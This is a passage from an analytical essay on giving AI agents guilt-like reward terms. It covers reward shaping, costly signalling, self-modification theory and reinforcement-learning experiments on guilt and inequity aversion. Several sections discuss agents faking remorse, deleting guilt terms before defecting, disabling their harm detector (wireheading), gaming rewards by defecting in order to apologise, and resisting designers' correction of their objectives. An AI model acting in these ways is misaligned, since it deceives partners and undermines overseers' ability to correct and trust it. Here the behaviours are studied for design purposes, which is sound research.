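A one-off deduction gives an agent no reason to make amends. A loss of 1.5 lowers the total for every later option equally, so it does not change how the options rank. DGC agents, which defect once and then reform, cooperate after losing γ only because the modellers wrote that change into the strategy.

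A deduction motivates repair only if it depends on whether the agent repairs. One design subtracts 0.2 every round until the agent compensates its partner by giving up 1. The agent then loses less by compensating whenever more than five rounds remain. The designer also has to make sure that the deductions and compensation together exceed what the agent gained by defecting. If defecting gained 1 and compensating took only 0.5, an agent could defect, compensate at once and come out 0.5 ahead every time. A direct rule would also work, such as requiring the agent to compensate a wronged partner before its next transaction.

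Another design seems closer to human guilt: the agent feels bad after the wrong and gets relief once it makes amends. Here a theorem about reward shaping creates an awkward problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a single agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the agent's optimal behaviour. The safe additions work like height on a hill. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and each move adds the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. (If the agent discounts future rewards, the formula discounts the new state's potential as well.)

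Suppose the state of owing amends has a potential of −1.5 and every other state has a potential of 0. Without discounting, defecting lowers the agent's reward by 1.5 and making amends raises it by 1.5, so the two changes cancel. If the task ends before the agent makes amends, the theorem requires the final state to have a potential of 0, so even an agent that never makes amends regains the 1.5. Guilt of this kind therefore cannot change which behaviour is best, and an agent that would do best by defecting will still learn to defect. It may still be useful, because Ng and colleagues found that well-chosen potentials can substantially shorten learning.

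A guilt term meant to change what the agent ultimately does therefore cannot follow the formula, so the theorem no longer rules out unwanted side effects. Suppose a designer subtracts 1.5 from the agent's reward for defecting and adds 2 for apologising. Each cycle of defection and apology earns a net bonus of 0.5, and the agent learns to defect so that it can apologise.

Designers of artificial curiosity already face this kind of problem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for novelty prefers a source of random change to its task. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell give broad criteria for limiting such harm. Directly specified penalties carry the same risk as guilt terms because the theorem concerns the form of the added reward, not its purpose.

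### Convincing a partner

The last claimed advantage is that guilt shows others that an agent is trustworthy. In the 2017 model, guilt does this because γ is lost fitness, so pretending to be sorry is unprofitable once γ exceeds c.

A number subtracted inside a reward function gives a partner no such evidence. An agent that defects on a cooperator still has a material payoff of 2, whatever its reward is. It can report that its guilt term deducted 1.5, but an agent without a guilt term can send the same message without giving up any payoff. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* likewise argues that people cannot easily observe one another's motives, so signals of a motive are reliable only if the sender has to give something up to send them.

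A deposit would be more convincing. Each agent hands over 1.5 in real resources before the game, gets it back if it cooperates, and forfeits it to its partner if it defects. An agent that defects on a cooperator keeps only 0.5, less than the 1 it would have had by cooperating, and the victim gets some compensation. Han reports that similar arrangements, in which agents agree in advance to pay compensation if they break a deal, produced more cooperation than punishment without prior agreement. They worked when arranging the deal took few enough resources relative to the benefit of cooperation, and high compensation kept out agents that agreed and then defected. But a deposit is a sanction, so somebody has to hold it and decide who defected, which brings back the monitoring problem.

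Programs, unlike people, can also let a partner inspect their code. Inspection would reveal a penalty as easily as a guilt term. It would not prove what the agent is pursuing, however, because a reward function shows what the training encouraged, and the trained agent's objective may be different.

### Why the results transfer badly

The evolutionary models and the fine calculation both give c as the minimum deduction, but for different reasons, so γ and a reward penalty are not the same quantity. In the 2017 model, γ has to exceed c so that agents who incur it without reforming lose fitness, whereas the deduction in a reward function has to exceed c so that the agent itself does better by cooperating.

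A γ of 10 eliminated guilt from the simulated population, because two DGC agents always defect on each other first and then each lose γ. An agent that learns from its reward can stop defecting and so avoid the deduction, whether it is 10 or 100. But too large a deduction can still do harm if the detector makes mistakes. With the misfires described earlier, an agent cooperating with a cooperator earns 1 − 0.1γ. If it can earn 0 by refusing to play, it will refuse once γ exceeds 10. So a reward deduction may also have an upper limit, but that limit depends on false alarms, not on survival in a population.

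A designer could instead choose the number using a Pigouvian tax from welfare economics. Defecting in the donation game deprives the partner of b, so the tax would be b, which is 2 in the running example. The agent then cooperates exactly when b > c, and the designer doesn't need to know c. Kaplow and Shavell find that human guilt should sometimes be weaker than this benchmark, because guilt is hard to instil, unpleasant to feel and limited in supply. It should sometimes be stronger, because a person who is deterred never has to feel it. These reasons mostly don't apply to a number in a program, because subtracting it does not in itself cause suffering and it doesn't lose its force with repetition. A designer could therefore sensibly start with a deduction of 2. In the 2017 simulations, however, a γ of 2 was already too high for DGC to be the most common strategy. The evolutionary results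 address a different problem, so they are the wrong source for a designer's choice of γ.

Models that keep motives separate from fitness are a closer match. In *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, individuals choose actions by optimising a function that includes a norm, but their reproduction depends on the payoffs they receive. Caring about the norm therefore affects an individual's reproductive success only by changing how that individual behaves. An artificial agent with a guilt term is in much the same position if its owners judge it by results.

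### Guilt as a remedy for short-sightedness

A designer might still get better results by giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced a framework in which the best reward function is the one whose learner scores highest on a separate measure of fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that this reward differs from the designer's goal when the agent is limited in some way, such as how far ahead it can plan.

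One of their experiments put a simulated bird in a small grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The designer's goal was to maximise the number of worms eaten. The bird could also get an internal reward for actions it had not tried recently. This reward made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, and gave no benefit to one that planned eight or more steps ahead, since that was far enough to find the worm from anywhere. It greatly helped birds with planning abilities between these two, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

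In a second experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but could see the worm only after reaching it. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 0.00001 worms per step, fewer than the 0.006 it ate by moving randomly. With the best internal reward, which weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, it ate 0.075 per step. A bird that could remember where it had already looked ate 0.115 per step without any such internal reward.

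The repeated donation game has a similar pattern. An agent that plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat and considers only the current round always defects and earns 2 in total. A guilt term of 1.5 makes it cooperate throughout and earn 10, so guilt corrects its short-sightedness, much as Frank argued it does for people. But an agent without guilt also cooperates if it considers both the current round and the next, because cooperating now and defecting next earns 3, while defecting in both rounds earns only 2. It repeats this calculation each round and cooperates until the last, when it defects and finishes with 11. Considering one more round therefore produces nearly as much cooperation as guilt does.

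The far-sighted agent's last defection leaves its partner with 8 instead of 10. A designer who cares about that loss can include the partner's payoff directly in the reward.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without computational limits would gain nothing from having a reward that differs from the designer's goal. If they are right, the better agents get at planning, the less useful guilt is as a remedy for short-sightedness. However, the environment in their framework responds only to what an agent does, not to the reward it has, so the framework leaves out partners who could see an agent's reward and might treat it differently as a result.

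Two perfect planners who know that their game lasts ten rounds will defect in every round, and both will earn 0. Each can predict that the other will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If each could verify that the other's objective included a deduction of 1.5 for defecting, both would cooperate throughout and earn 10. Even an agent with unlimited foresight could therefore benefit from an objective that made defection unattractive, provided that others could see the objective and trust it to stay in place.

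## Would an agent keep a guilt term it could delete?

Partners have little reason to trust an objective that an agent might delete when it becomes inconvenient. Economists studied a version of this problem by asking whether a selfish person would want a conscience.

### Choosing a conscience

In his 1987 paper, Frank treated tastes as something a person might select for their material results. He was interested in tastes that solve commitment problems, in which people would gain by binding themselves to do something they will later not want to do. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to free his hostage. The hostage promises not to go to the police, but both of them know that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free, so the kidnapper kills him. Schelling suggested that the hostage could confess to a crime of his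 own, which the kidnapper could then use to blackmail him. A hostage who could not bear to break his word would not need to confess, provided the kidnapper knew this about him.

Uno (鵜野, 2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's paper, reconstructs the model, in which people are honest or dishonest by nature. Two people can form a full partnership, which is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where honest people never cheat and dishonest people always do. They can also form a limited partnership, which needs no trust and gives each the same payoff as mutual cheating. With the payoffs of the running example, two honest people in a full partnership get 1 each. If only one is honest, the cheat gets 2 and the honest partner gets −1. Mutual cheating and limited partnerships give each person 0. An honest person should therefore risk a full partnership only if the other person is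 at least 50% likely to be honest.

To judge this, people rely on a signal such as a blush or a tone of voice. The signal is higher on average in honest people but also varies by chance. In Uno's numerical example, dishonest people's signals fall between 0 and 4 and honest people's between 1 and 5, so a signal above 4 can come only from an honest person. Everyone wants a partner with a high signal, and people end up with partners whose signals are about as high as their own.

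When honest people are very rare, almost everybody with a signal below 4 is dishonest, so only people above 4 form full partnerships. About 14% of honest people have such a signal and get 1 each. Everyone else gets 0, so honest people average 0.14, dishonest people average 0, and honesty spreads. When dishonest people are very rare, everyone trusts anybody with a signal above 1. About 86% of dishonest people have such a signal and get 2 each, so dishonest people average 1.72, honest people average 1, and dishonesty spreads. Because each type spreads when it is rare, the population ends up mixed. With these numbers, the two types do equally well when very roughly half the population is honest. If the signal were perfectly reliable, honest people would find each other every time and the dishonest would die out.

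Frank's answer is a qualified yes. A selfish person who could choose should want a conscience while consciences are scarce, but prefer not to have one once they are common enough.

Honest people can get started in Frank's model only because some of them, those with signals above 4, are impossible to imitate. Suppose instead that dishonest people sometimes give off every signal that honest people do, and that the most trustworthy signal is nine times as common among the honest. If 5% of the population is honest, somebody with that signal is honest only about 32% of the time. Nobody risks a full partnership, both types get 0, and honesty has no advantage until honest people somehow reach 10% of the population. Uno accepts that perfect imitation would make the signal useless but argues that imitation usually has disadvantages of its own. That is reasonable for blushing, but a program can copy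 another program's message with almost no effort.

### Visible and hidden preferences

Later economists asked Frank's question more generally. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach, which separates motives from fitness, as some models of norms do. An agent's objective can include guilt, altruism or spite, but it survives only if the behaviour it produces leads to high enough fitness.

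The results depend heavily on what players know about each other. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) reviews a large body of work on this, including a 2007 paper by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya. In this work, when players know each other's preferences, selection leads away from simply maximising one's own payoff. One of Alger and Weibull's examples is a manager whose contract rewards sales as well as profits. If the rival firm knows about the contract, this manager can make more profit than one who cares only about profit, because the rival expects aggressive competition and holds back.

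This is encouraging for visible objectives, but it doesn't support guilt in particular. Alger and Weibull note that spite can be advantageous when others know about it, and that altruism can be a disadvantage. In the one-shot donation game, an agent that shows a selfish partner its guilt term gets −1, since the partner will defect anyway. Showing the term helps only if the partner's behaviour depends on it, or if agents can choose their partners, as in Frank's model.

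The assumption that players can read each other's preferences is also a strong one. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* identify it as the main difficulty with the approach. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied players who meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, and found that selfish types prevail. Selection leads to behaviour that forms a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so a hidden guilt term that made its owner cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would die out.

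Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but dropped the assumption that players meet at random. Their index of assortativity, σ, compares two chances of meeting a member of the majority type: the chance for somebody who belongs to that type and the chance for a very rare mutant. The index is the first minus the second. It is 0 when everyone meets at random and 0.5 when siblings interact. They then asked which objective could resist invasion by all others and found one that mixes selfishness with a moral rule:

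u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against a partner who plays y. The second part is what the agent would get if its partner acted the same way, a version of Kant's advice to act only on rules that everyone could follow. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality, and its stable value is σ.

In the donation game, switching from defection to cooperation changes the first payoff by −c and the second by b − c. The weighted change is κb − c, so the agent cooperates when κ is above c/b, which is 0.5 in the running example. Hidden morality can therefore sustain cooperation if σ is above 0.5. The mutants' payoffs give the same threshold, since a rare family of defectors averages 2(1 − σ), which is less than the cooperators' 1 only when σ exceeds 0.5. A guilt term that produced the same behaviour would survive equally well, although this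 formula includes neither past wrongs nor any punishment for them.

Assortment works against families of defectors because they increasingly meet one another. But a single agent that deletes its own guilt term doesn't change its partners, so it still gets 2 from every cooperator it meets, however high σ is. If the same edit applied to a thousand copies of a program that mostly dealt with each other, each copy would get 0 from meeting another, where it used to get 1. So a fleet that edits itself as a unit has a reason to keep its guilt term that a lone agent lacks.

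### Deleting guilt before a ten-round match

In a repeated game, partners have time to respond to an edit. The table covers a ten-round donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and a guilt cost of 1.5. The partner is a DGC agent, which defects in the first round and is then ready to reform. Our agent can rewrite itself before the match. The first four rows follow from the payoff matrices of Pereira and colleagues, and the last sets the guilt cost to zero for an agent that still displays guilt. All figures are totals over the match.

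| The agent's choice | Partner reforms only if it sees cooperation or guilt | Partner reforms regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep guilt and reform after one defection** | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| **Keep guilt and go on defecting** | 3 | 3 |
| **Delete guilt and always defect** | 0 | 18 |
| **Delete guilt and always cooperate** | 8 | 8 |
| **Fake guilt free of charge and always defect** | 18 | 18 |

An agent that deletes its guilt in order to defect does much worse in the left column and much better in the right, because the partner keeps cooperating with a defector that shows no remorse only in the right column.

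The fourth row counts against the idea that agents with social guilt would choose to keep it. Plain cooperators outscore DGC agents whenever γ exceeds c, so an agent that can rewrite its behaviour as well as its guilt would do better to cooperate from the start. Enough such edits would set off the cycle from social guilt to defection.

Faking beats everything else in the left column. Partners can prevent this by spotting fakes, and how good they must be at it depends on how often they check. If the partner checks only once, before the match, faking earns 18 whenever it gets past the check, so the partner must catch at least 58% of fakers to bring the average below 7.5. If the partner instead checks every display, with an independent chance of seeing through each one, and stops cooperating for good when it does, a chance of just over 18% is enough.

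A partner who inspects the agent only at the start will also miss a later, more profitable edit. Suppose the agent keeps its guilt term for nine rounds, deletes it just before the tenth and last, and then defects. It ends up with 8.5 instead of 7.5, and its partner has no later round in which to respond. If both agents foresee such edits, cooperation unravels from the last round backwards, just as it does between selfish planners. A partner therefore needs some assurance about the agent's future edits as well as its present code. A designer can provide this either by making the term impossible to remove or by building an agent that wouldn't want to remove it. Whether an agent would want to remove it depends on how it evaluates changes to itself.

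### Who judges the edit

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will try to protect their objectives from modification. An agent expects more of what it wants to happen if its future self wants the same thing, so its current goal gives it a reason not to change that goal. On this view, a guilt term should be safe from deletion, at least in an agent that cares about the wrongs the term counts.

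Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At every step in their model, an agent chooses both an action and the utility function that its next self will use. The three kinds of agent differ in how they score the resulting future.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. A *realistic* agent uses its current function and foresees that an edited self will behave differently. An *ignorant* agent also uses its current function, but predicts that no edit will change its behavior.

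The right column of the earlier table shows how much this matters. In that column, the partner cooperates after the first round whatever happens, and the agent weighs keeping its guilt term and reforming against deleting the term and always defecting. The last row adds selection on material payoff, which involves no judgement by the agent. This row assumes that guilt lowers the agent's objective but not its material payoff, so the material payoff from keeping the term is 9.

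| Standard | Keep guilt | Delete guilt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future objective (hedonistic)** | 7.5 | 18 | Deletes |
| **Present objective (realistic)** | 7.5 | 3 | Keeps |
| **Present objective, effects unforeseen (ignorant)** | 7.5 | 7.5 | Indifferent |
| **Selection on material payoff** | 9 | 18 | Deletion spreads |

The realistic agent can see that its edited self would collect 18 and feel no guilt. But its present objective subtracts 1.5 for each of the ten defections, whether or not the later self minds them, so it values the edit at 18 − 15 = 3, the figure in the second row. If γ is the deduction per defection, the agent prefers to keep the term when 9 − γ > 18 − 10γ, which simplifies to γ > 1, where 1 is again the cost of cooperating. If γ were smaller, the agent would defect even with its guilt term in place. It would have no need to delete the term, because its present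 objective would still subtract γ for every defection.

If the partner responds to visible guilt, even a hedonistic agent prefers keeping the term to deleting it, by 7.5 to 0. But that comparison leaves out the agent's best option. Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that awards the maximum to everything. In their example, an agent built to win at chess types its moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it enter a command that resets its utility function to 1 forever. After that, winning no longer affects its utility. An agent that would do this would discard every goal its designers gave it, pleasant or unpleasant, so the problem isn't specific to guilt.

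A realistic chess player declines the same command, because its later self would play worse chess and its present self cares about chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when the change is strictly better. Everitt and colleagues went further and allowed the agent to break ties in any way. Any edits it makes still leave its future choices as good as before by its original standard.

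The ignorant agent could lose its guilt by accident. It might rewrite its code to run faster and drop the guilt term in the process, because it doesn't foresee that the edit will change its behaviour. Whether the edited version spread would then depend on selection. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent doesn't need a penalty on every self-modification to prevent such accidents, and that this penalty would also block useful edits, such as a harmless increase in speed.

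A designer won't always want a guilt term to last. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will also resist its designers when they try to correct a mistaken utility function. Suppose a designer gives an agent a guilt term that counts ordinary competition as a wrong, and later wants to fix it. The agent would have reason to resist, because by its current objective the corrected version would commit wrongs without guilt. The more strongly an agent resists losing its guilt term, the more important it is to get the term right before installing it, or to give the agent a separate reason to accept correction.

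Omohundro also allows for exceptional systems that do want to change their objectives, and Frank's chooser looks like one of them. Suppose a selfish agent expects to meet partners that respond to visible guilt, and it can only install a guilt term or keep defecting. Installing the term yields a material payoff of 9 and refusing yields 0, so the selfish agent would install it. It would then judge further edits by an objective that includes guilt, which gives it a reason to keep the term. Guilt could therefore be easier to acquire than to give up, even for an agent that started out caring only about itself. This works only if guilt is difficult to fake, because the selfish agent would rather fake it for a payoff of 18 than install it for 9.

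Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic standard with agents that optimise their reward at each moment, as in reinforcement learning. But an ordinary learning algorithm that updates its behaviour isn't modifying itself in their sense, and a trained agent's objective may differ from the reward that shaped it. Their proofs also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and how. The mathematics gives the conditions under which guilt would last, but researchers have to test systems that can edit themselves, including those built on language models, to find out whether any meet them.

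### Penalising the harm or the signal

An agent can keep its objective exactly as it is and still get rid of its guilt. Consider two guilt terms:

- **Harm term:** material payoff − 1.5 × the number of times the agent has wronged a partner
- **Signal term:** material payoff − 1.5 × the number of times its wrong-detector has fired

As long as the detector works, the harm term and the signal term give the same number. Now suppose the agent can switch the detector off, and its partner again cooperates regardless. Under the harm term, switching it off and always defecting is worth 18 − 15 = 3, so the agent leaves the detector on and reforms. Under the signal term, the same plan is worth the full 18, because a disabled detector never fires. A realistic agent with a signal term would therefore disable the detector to score higher on the same objective it has been careful to preserve.

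Everitt and colleagues show that the realistic chess player won't rewrite its own utility function, but it might still rewrite the chessboard program so that the program reports a win. Researchers call tampering with the evidence or the reward *wireheading*. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from self-modification, and their theorem doesn't cover it.

This is consistent with Omohundro's expectation that advanced systems will protect their measuring equipment as well as their objectives, because whether the detector is worth protecting depends on what the agent cares about. An agent with a harm term wants to avoid wronging its partners and needs the detector to know when it is about to, whereas for an agent with a signal term the detector is a nuisance. Everitt and colleagues note that a utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, which can prevent some kinds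 of tampering, while a pure reward-seeker values only the last number it received.

An agent with a signal term also has subtler options, such as avoiding finding out what happened to its partner or sending its orders through a second program that the detector doesn't watch. Social guilt excuses defection against a partner that defects without remorse, so an agent that classifies its partners itself gains by deciding that they are hostile. If it can provoke them into defecting, it doesn't have to lie. A carelessly written harm term would also allow this tactic.

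So the designer should want a harm term, but training may not reliably produce one. As in the earlier example of the defection log, an agent that learned to avoid harm and one that learned to avoid the signal could have identical training records. A direct test would let the agent switch off its detector in a setting where the harm would continue. If the agent left the detector on, that would be some evidence of a harm term, although it might have done so because it suspected a test.

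### Could guilt arise by itself?

Theodor Cimpeanu, who led the network simulations, suggested to Science News that the functional side of emotions might emerge by itself in groups of AIs that can mutate or program themselves. The simulations are not evidence for this, because they include guilt from the start. Mutation and self-programming are also very different ways for guilt to appear.

In a population of 100 agents that all defect, a complete social DGC agent that arises by mutation gets 0 against everyone. Its neighbours also get 0, so it is at no disadvantage. If a second such mutant appears by chance, the two get 7.5 when they meet. This raises the mutants' average to about 0.08, compared with 0 for the defectors, and the mutants begin to spread.

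The complete mutant needs several separate habits: it has to feel guilt, show it, change its behaviour afterwards, watch for the same signs in its partner, and hold back when they are missing. These habits would normally have to evolve one at a time. A mutant that reforms but doesn't watch its partner loses 10.5 in every match with a defector. One that displays guilt but never reforms does no worse than its neighbours, but it gains nothing until others respond to the display. Most of the habits are useless or harmful without the others, so a simulation that introduces them all in a single mutation skips the hardest step in the evolution of guilt.

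A self-programming agent could write the whole bundle at once. But an agent clever enough to do this for the sake of its own payoff could also compare its options, and it would choose to fake guilt without giving anything up. Sarita Rosenstock raises the practical version of this problem in the same article. It is hard to say what an AI could verifiably sacrifice, other than money, and a present-day chatbot gives up almost nothing by apologising. A misaligned system could express remorse and then do the same thing again. If apologies require no sacrifice, fluent apologies are the most likely result. Partners that learned from experience would then ignore them, so apologising would bring the agent no benefit.

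If guilt must really lower an agent's payoff, the agent can't fake it, but a self-programming agent still has better options than guilt. It can cooperate from the first round and get a payoff of 8, or it can reciprocate without punishing itself. Guilt does better if it lowers only the agent's objective and not its material payoff, which is then 9, more than the unconditional cooperator gets. But outsiders find purely internal deductions the hardest to verify, so partners would need to keep inspecting the agent's workings.

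Cimpeanu's suggestion could therefore hold, but only under fairly special conditions: partners must be able to tell real guilt from fake, edits must be slow or hard to reverse, and selection must not favour some simpler way of cooperating. A proper test would start with agents that have no guilt, let selection or learning set the size of the guilt term, and let displays of remorse that don't reduce an agent's payoff compete with displays that do.

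## Experiments with learning agents given guilt-like rewards

Researchers have been adding guilt-like terms to the rewards of learning agents since at least 2018, mostly with small neural networks in simulated worlds. These terms have often made selfish learners cooperate. But none of the experiments described here compared a guilt term with a separate plain penalty of equal size, and none let an agent change the term. In several cases, simple arithmetic shows how well a plain penalty would probably have worked.

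### Letting a partner down

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the economists' idea of guilt aversion, a loss of utility from giving others less than one believes they expected. Their agents add this term to their material payoff:

guilt term = −θ · max(0, φ − r_other)

Here r_other is the partner's material payoff, φ is the payoff the agent thinks its partner expected, and θ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. If φ is 30 and the partner gets 20, an agent with θ = 3 loses 30. If the partner gets 30 or more, the agent loses nothing.

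The agents played the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In one version, each gets 40 if both hunt stag and 20 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 30. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, players have no reason to exploit a cooperator, since they get 40 by cooperating too and only 30 by hunting hare. They may still fail to cooperate out of mistrust, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than two thirds likely to do the same. The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, it is easier for guilt to promote it here than in a prisoner's dilemma.

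Calculating φ requires some theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. Each agent keeps one belief about how likely its partner is to cooperate and another about how likely the partner thinks *it* is to cooperate. After each game, it updates them as follows:

1. It predicts the partner's choice, assuming that the partner maximises its own payoff given the second belief.
2. It becomes more confident in this kind of reasoning if the prediction was right, and less confident if it was wrong.
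3. It moves the first belief towards the prediction, by a fraction equal to its confidence.
4. It moves the second belief towards what it actually did, by the same fraction.

The agent then sets φ to the partner's average payoff under the two beliefs. If both beliefs are 50%, φ is 22.5.

### Removing the bad equilibrium

Nguyen and colleagues showed that strong enough guilt leaves cooperation as the only pure equilibrium. The difficult case is a partner who hunts hare. By hunting stag anyway, the agent gets 0 instead of 20 but raises its partner's payoff from 20 to 30. It will do this only if the guilt it avoids is worth more than 20. Writing k, m and g for the payoffs of 30, 20 and 0, the condition is

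θ > (m − g) / (min(φ, k) − m), with φ > m.

θ must be above 2 if φ is 30, and above 8 if φ is 22.5. If φ is 20 or less, no amount of guilt is enough, because a partner who expects 20 and gets it has no reason to be disappointed. Pessimistic agents therefore need to raise their expectations during training before guilt can help them.

The table compares guilt with a fixed penalty for hunting hare. Each cell gives the agent's reward.

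| The agent's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 40 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare, no deduction** | 30 | 20 |
| **Hunt hare, guilt term (θ = 3, φ = 30)** | −60 | −10 |
| **Hunt hare, fixed penalty of 30** | 0 | −10 |

Both deductions make hunting stag the better choice whatever the partner does. Any fixed penalty above 20 would have the same effect, even on agents whose partners expected nothing from them.

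The guilt term isn't easier to implement, either. Nguyen and colleagues assume that after each game, both agents observe whether the other's policy was cooperative. This is a strong assumption, because real agents would have to infer that from behaviour. It also undercuts the case for guilt, because a designer who can already label a policy as uncooperative can simply deduct 21 from the agent's reward.

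In one of the tests, θ was 200, which means guilt removes the bad equilibrium when φ exceeds 20.1. If a partner expected 25 and got 20, guilt would lower the agent's reward by 1,000. The agent can win at most 40, so its own winnings count for very little in comparison.

Such a high θ can also hide a quirk in the algorithm. The agent updates its beliefs before it computes φ, so a betrayal lowers the expectation that the agent has disappointed. Suppose both agents were certain of a stag hunt, so that φ was 40, and the agent then hunts hare. If its confidence is 0.9, φ falls to 4 before the agent calculates its guilt, but with θ = 200 that still means a deduction of 800. If its confidence is 1, φ falls to 0 and the agent loses nothing.

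### How the guilt-averse agents did

In the test with θ = 200, pairs of agents started at many different probabilities of cooperating and played for 500 steps. Agents that kept updating their second belief cooperated more than guilt-averse agents that didn't, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate. Since both types had guilt, the comparison shows that tracking expectations helped but not whether guilt did.

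Another test came closer to isolating guilt. Agents in each group played 5,000 rounds of a Stag Hunt with smaller payoffs, in random pairs. In large groups, agents with theory of mind but no guilt learned to cooperate much more slowly than agents with both. Groups of guilt-averse agents also earned more than groups of Pavlov agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after matching their partner's choice and less likely after a mismatch. A single guilt-averse agent raised earnings in a small group of Pavlov agents.

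Nguyen and colleagues also trained neural networks to play on a four-by-four grid, where the agents walked to a moving stag or to fixed hares. Selfish learners failed to cooperate wherever they started. When the agents started near the stag, guilt-averse agents did about as well as inequity-averse agents, whose reward falls when they earn more or less than others. When they started near the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster, and those that updated both beliefs learned fastest.

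In a larger game, the guilt term helped teams of two and four learn to attack a dangerous beast worth 300 instead of collecting treasures worth 10. An agent counted as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once in an episode, so designers had to define cooperation in advance, just as they would for a penalty. The comparison with selfish learners shows that some change to the reward was useful, but it doesn't show whether guilt works better than a fixed penalty for uncooperative play, because none of the comparison agents had one.

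### Earning more than others

The inequity-averse agents in that comparison follow a design from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. It adapts a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt devised for people. For agent i in a group of N, the reward is

u_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

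where r_i is the agent's material payoff at that moment and each sum runs over the other agents. Because agents earn at different times, the formula compares running totals of past earnings, written e, which fade with time. The α part penalises being behind and the β part penalises being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe these as simple models of envy and guilt.

Suppose five agents have running totals of 10, 6, 6, 2 and 2. The leader is ahead of the others by 6 on average, so with a guilt weight of β = 0.05 it loses 0.3. An agent with a total of 2 is behind by 4 on average, so with α = 5 it loses 20. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values, and these weights gave the strongest results. Even a small guilt weight can add up, because the deduction recurs at every step while the agent's lead lasts. If running totals fade by 2.5% per step, a single apple worth 1 can eventually lead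 to total deductions of about 2.

The β term is "guilt" only in a loose sense. It penalizes an agent for getting ahead through luck or hard work, but not for harming somebody who earns more than it does. It represents guilt in the strict sense only when the agent got ahead at someone else's expense.

Hughes and colleagues tested the design in two five-agent games that reward eating apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to impose a fine that reduces another agent's reward by 50.

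In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt penalty for being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned, and the group earned far more than selfish learners did. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it. A single envious agent could make the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much, but the fines destroyed much of what the group gained.

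Hughes and colleagues suggest that cleaning is an easy way for a guilty agent to reduce its lead, because it makes apples grow for others. In Harvest, an agent's lead depends on where the apples happen to be, so the agent learns less about restraint from the penalty.

Hughes and colleagues also found that delaying the guilt penalty removed its benefit in Cleanup. The harm from a dirty river builds up slowly, whereas the guilt penalty normally arrives soon after an agent gets ahead. The result fits Frank's idea that guilt corrects for short-sightedness, but they did not test an immediate penalty for staying in the orchard while the river was dirty, which might have helped in the same way.

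Besides speeding up learning, the guilt penalty made agents more generous. In a separate two-player game, an agent could press a button that gave away its own apples, which could only lower its material payoff. Agents with the penalty pressed it significantly more often than selfish learners did. But Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt resolved the dilemma only when most of the group had it. Non-social guilt has a similar weakness in the evolutionary models.

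### What newer versions of inequity aversion changed

The original design requires every agent to see the others' rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this requirement in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Their agents learn to predict their own rewards, then use the same predictor to estimate other agents' rewards from what those agents see and do. The agents can also estimate how much reward another agent is likely to get later from its current position.

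This second estimate mattered for guilt. When agents saw others' true rewards in a version of Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead made them stop eating apples, because an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. Agents that took future earnings into account avoided this mistake. Each of the five did about a fifth of the cleaning, ate about a fifth of the apples, and earned about 270.

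Agents that valued others' earnings produced more in total, about 1,530 apples, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. A designer's choice between guilt about being ahead and plain altruism may therefore depend on how much equality matters.

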